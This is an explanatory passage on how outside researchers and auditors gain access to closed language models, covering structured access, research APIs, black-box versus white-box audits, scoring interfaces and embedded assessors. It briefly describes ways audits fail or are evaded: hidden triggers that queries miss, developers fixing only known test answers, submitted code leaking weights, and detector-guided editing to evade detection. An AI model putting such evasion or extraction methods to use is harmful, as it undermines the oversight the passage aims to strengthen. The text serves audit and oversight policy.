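Researchers need to use the model itself to repeat an experiment, so detection services don't help them. Most proposals for giving them access start from an idea in Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). The developer keeps the model and controls how people interact with it, through software and rules about who may use it. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the limits by modifying or reproducing the system.

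An ordinary API is a simple form of structured access. A developer could give vetted researchers more than customers get, such as probabilities or internal states, without releasing the weights. Structured access can help people who want to detect generated text or repeat a study, but by Shevlane's definition it is meant to prevent people from rebuilding the model.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to find out what access they need. Limited access affected which projects researchers chose, and some dropped work on behaviour that only the most capable models show. Researchers could often observe what a model did but not explain it, because they didn't know how the developer had built or trained the model.

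People needed very different levels of access. Those testing models for dangerous or useful abilities could often manage with ordinary replies, preferably with the option of fine-tuning the model first. Those studying how a model works needed to see its internal states, and often to change them.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a separate "research API" for trusted researchers, with strong security and five additions to an ordinary one:

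- information about the model's size, training data and fine-tuning, and about exactly which model is answering
- output probabilities and a choice of sampling methods
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning, with details of how it works
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Most items on this list would help with detection or replication. For example, a family of models would let researchers test whether a detector trained on a small model works on a larger one, as OpenAI's GPT-2 releases did.

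Ordinary APIs have since moved away from these recommendations by dropping log-probabilities and sampling settings. A research API would therefore have to restore features that paying customers once had, as well as add new ones.

Michaelov and colleagues also suggest that developers host the language model without the surrounding software, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. If that is too demanding, developers could let researchers switch parts of that software on and off.

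### Why queries are not enough for an audit

An auditor has to judge whether a system is safe or fair, and may need to find problems that the developer has missed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors can't do this properly if they can only send questions and read the replies. They give several reasons:

- A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and can miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger.
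- The parts of a system are hard to test separately. If a filter blocks a harmful reply, the auditor can't tell what the model would have done without it.
- Results depend on the questions. A developer that knows the questions can correct those particular answers and leave the underlying fault in place.
- Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable. A system can pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

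More access makes more techniques possible:

| What the auditor has | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Queries | Standard tests, attacks written by hand, automated trial and error |
| Probabilities | Automated attacks that use small changes in probability as a guide |
| Gradients, which show how each internal number affects the result | Faster and more reliable searches for inputs that cause failures |
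| Weights and internal states | Study of the mechanisms behind a behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Searches for harmful abilities that training has hidden but not removed |
| Documents, code and training data | Tracing a fault to its cause, and choosing better tests |

This argument addresses a different question from Bucknall and Trager's finding that replies were enough for many evaluations, though the two seem to conflict. Bucknall and Trager described the tests that evaluators were running in 2023, whereas the later paper, which Bucknall also co-wrote, argues that such tests can't support strong conclusions about safety. Researchers in the earlier study also thought evaluation should move beyond observing behaviour.

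In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The risk that someone steals the weights is a better argument against direct access.

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer can let auditors run any analysis they like on its own servers without letting them download the model's parameters. The auditors could measure internal states, compute gradients and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and suggest combining it with secure rooms and legal agreements like those in other audited industries.

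A developer could let researchers send code to its servers, run it on a fixed version of the model and take away only the results. This would suit replication well. It would also make every detector described in earlier sections possible, because the code could compute the full probability distribution over tokens at each position. The obstacle is that someone must check the code, since a program that can read the model's internal states can also hide parts of the weights in its output.

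### An interface that only scores text

More modestly, developers could offer a service that accepts a passage and returns its log-probability under the model. The service would not generate text, so nobody could use it to write spam, phishing messages or instructions for a weapon.

Bucknall and Trager mention a feature they call "scoring", which lets a user name certain tokens and see their probabilities at each position of the model's output. A service built to score passages would need one request to check a 500-token essay. With Bucknall and Trager's feature, an investigator would have to submit the opening and ask about the next token, then repeat this for every token.

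A scoring service may only modestly improve detection of ordinary text, since Binoculars can already identify GPT-4's text with two small open models. It would probably help more with disguised text, unusual languages, or a new model whose style the available substitute models don't match. It would be less useful for a reasoning model, whose probabilities depend on its hidden reasoning.

Providing log-probabilities might help replication more than detection, because many tests of grammar, confidence and contamination rely on them. Researchers can often use open models in place of a closed one for detection, but not to study the closed model's own behaviour.

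The drawback is that scores leak information about the model, as the tests on Babbage showed. To find a hidden size of 2,048, an outsider could choose 2,100 openings and 2,100 possible next tokens and get a score for every combination, which takes about 4.4 million requests (2,100 × 2,100). Returning one total for the passage instead of a score for each token wouldn't prevent this, because the outsider could score the opening separately and subtract that score from the total.

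A daily limit on each user's requests would prevent extraction if the developer knew who its users were. At 1,000 requests a day, one person would need about 12 years to send enough. With 24,000 fraudulent accounts, the number Anthropic gave in its report on distillation, it would take less than five hours. A service for a few hundred verified researchers is therefore much safer than one open to every customer.

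Distillation is harder to rule out. A competitor could generate a passage with its own model, submit it for scoring, and train its model to give higher probability to the tokens that are likely under the closed model. Rounding the scores would make them less useful for this. The developer could also run a detector such as Fast-DetectGPT itself and return only the final score, which would still help an investigator but would be little use for most other research.

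People trying to avoid detection could also use any of these services, or a public watermark detector, to recheck a passage as they edited it until its score looked human. This is another reason to restrict access to such tools.

A developer might also object to providing scores because they could help an author who is suing the company. Unusually high scores for a book or article can suggest that the model saw it in training. Researchers would welcome the same information as a check for contamination.

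### Access programmes and safe harbours

The programmes that companies offer most researchers are much more limited than these proposals. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered approved applicants up to $1,000 in API credit, and Anthropic has a similar scheme focused on safety research. Credit makes a study cheaper, but it pays for the same API that customers use, so researchers who receive it get no more log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra than anyone else.

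Anthropic's continued research access to Claude Opus 3 is more useful for replication, but it covers only one model.

Some researchers also risk losing their accounts. Testing a model's safeguards often means trying to make it misbehave, which companies' terms usually forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for doing such research in good faith. Several companies already protected people who reported conventional security flaws, but some kept the final say over who was acting in good faith.

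A safe harbour could help detection researchers who send large numbers of automated requests to collect samples, or who study how people remove watermarks. It wouldn't give them any new information from the model, and a promise not to suspend an account is of little use once the company has retired the model version they are studying.

### Embedded assessors

A few organisations now have much closer access to the models. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

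OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each has an agreed area of work. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within an agreed scope |
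| Can the company block a report? | No | They publish independently |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |
| Delays | Not among the announced terms | OpenAI can request them |

This answers part of Casper and colleagues' criticism, because people from outside the company can now examine things that customers never see. It is also one of the few ways to check claims about models that companies use only internally.

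Giving outside assessors access to a model does little for someone who wants to repeat a published experiment. Assessors choose their work to answer questions about safety, and there are too few of them to check ordinary research. Other scientists have to trust an assessor's result, as they had to trust the company's, because they can't test the model themselves. Redactions could also remove details needed to repeat the test, such as the model's size or training method.

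A small extension could make the arrangement more useful without requiring the company to release the weights. An assessor could run other researchers' code on a fixed version of a model and publish the results, confirm that the model behind an API hasn't changed, or measure how well public detectors recognise text from an internal model.

Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. These audits check compliance with state law, so they won't by themselves give scientists access to a model.

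### Which access serves which task

No single form of access meets every need. Each row of this table shows what outsiders can do with one form of access alone. "Repeating a study" assumes that the model version they need is still available.

| Access | Zero-shot detection | Trained detection | Repeating a study | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies | Only with a stand-in | Yes, with enough samples | Studies of behaviour | Partial imitation through distillation, if the terms allow it |
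| Replies with log-probabilities for the written tokens | Only with a stand-in | Yes | Also studies of the model's confidence in its replies | More efficient imitation |
| Scores for supplied text | Yes, though some methods need estimates | No, without samples | Studies that compare sentences or answers | Reveals a few design details |
| Watermark check or output matching | Not needed if the check succeeds | Can label real documents | No | No |
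| Analysis on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, including internal states | No, by design |
| Embedded assessor | Only if the assessor runs it | Only if the assessor collects samples | The assessor can, but other researchers can't | No |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, including internal states | Not without the data and recipe |
| Weights, training data, code and checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes, including studies of training | Yes, with enough computing power |
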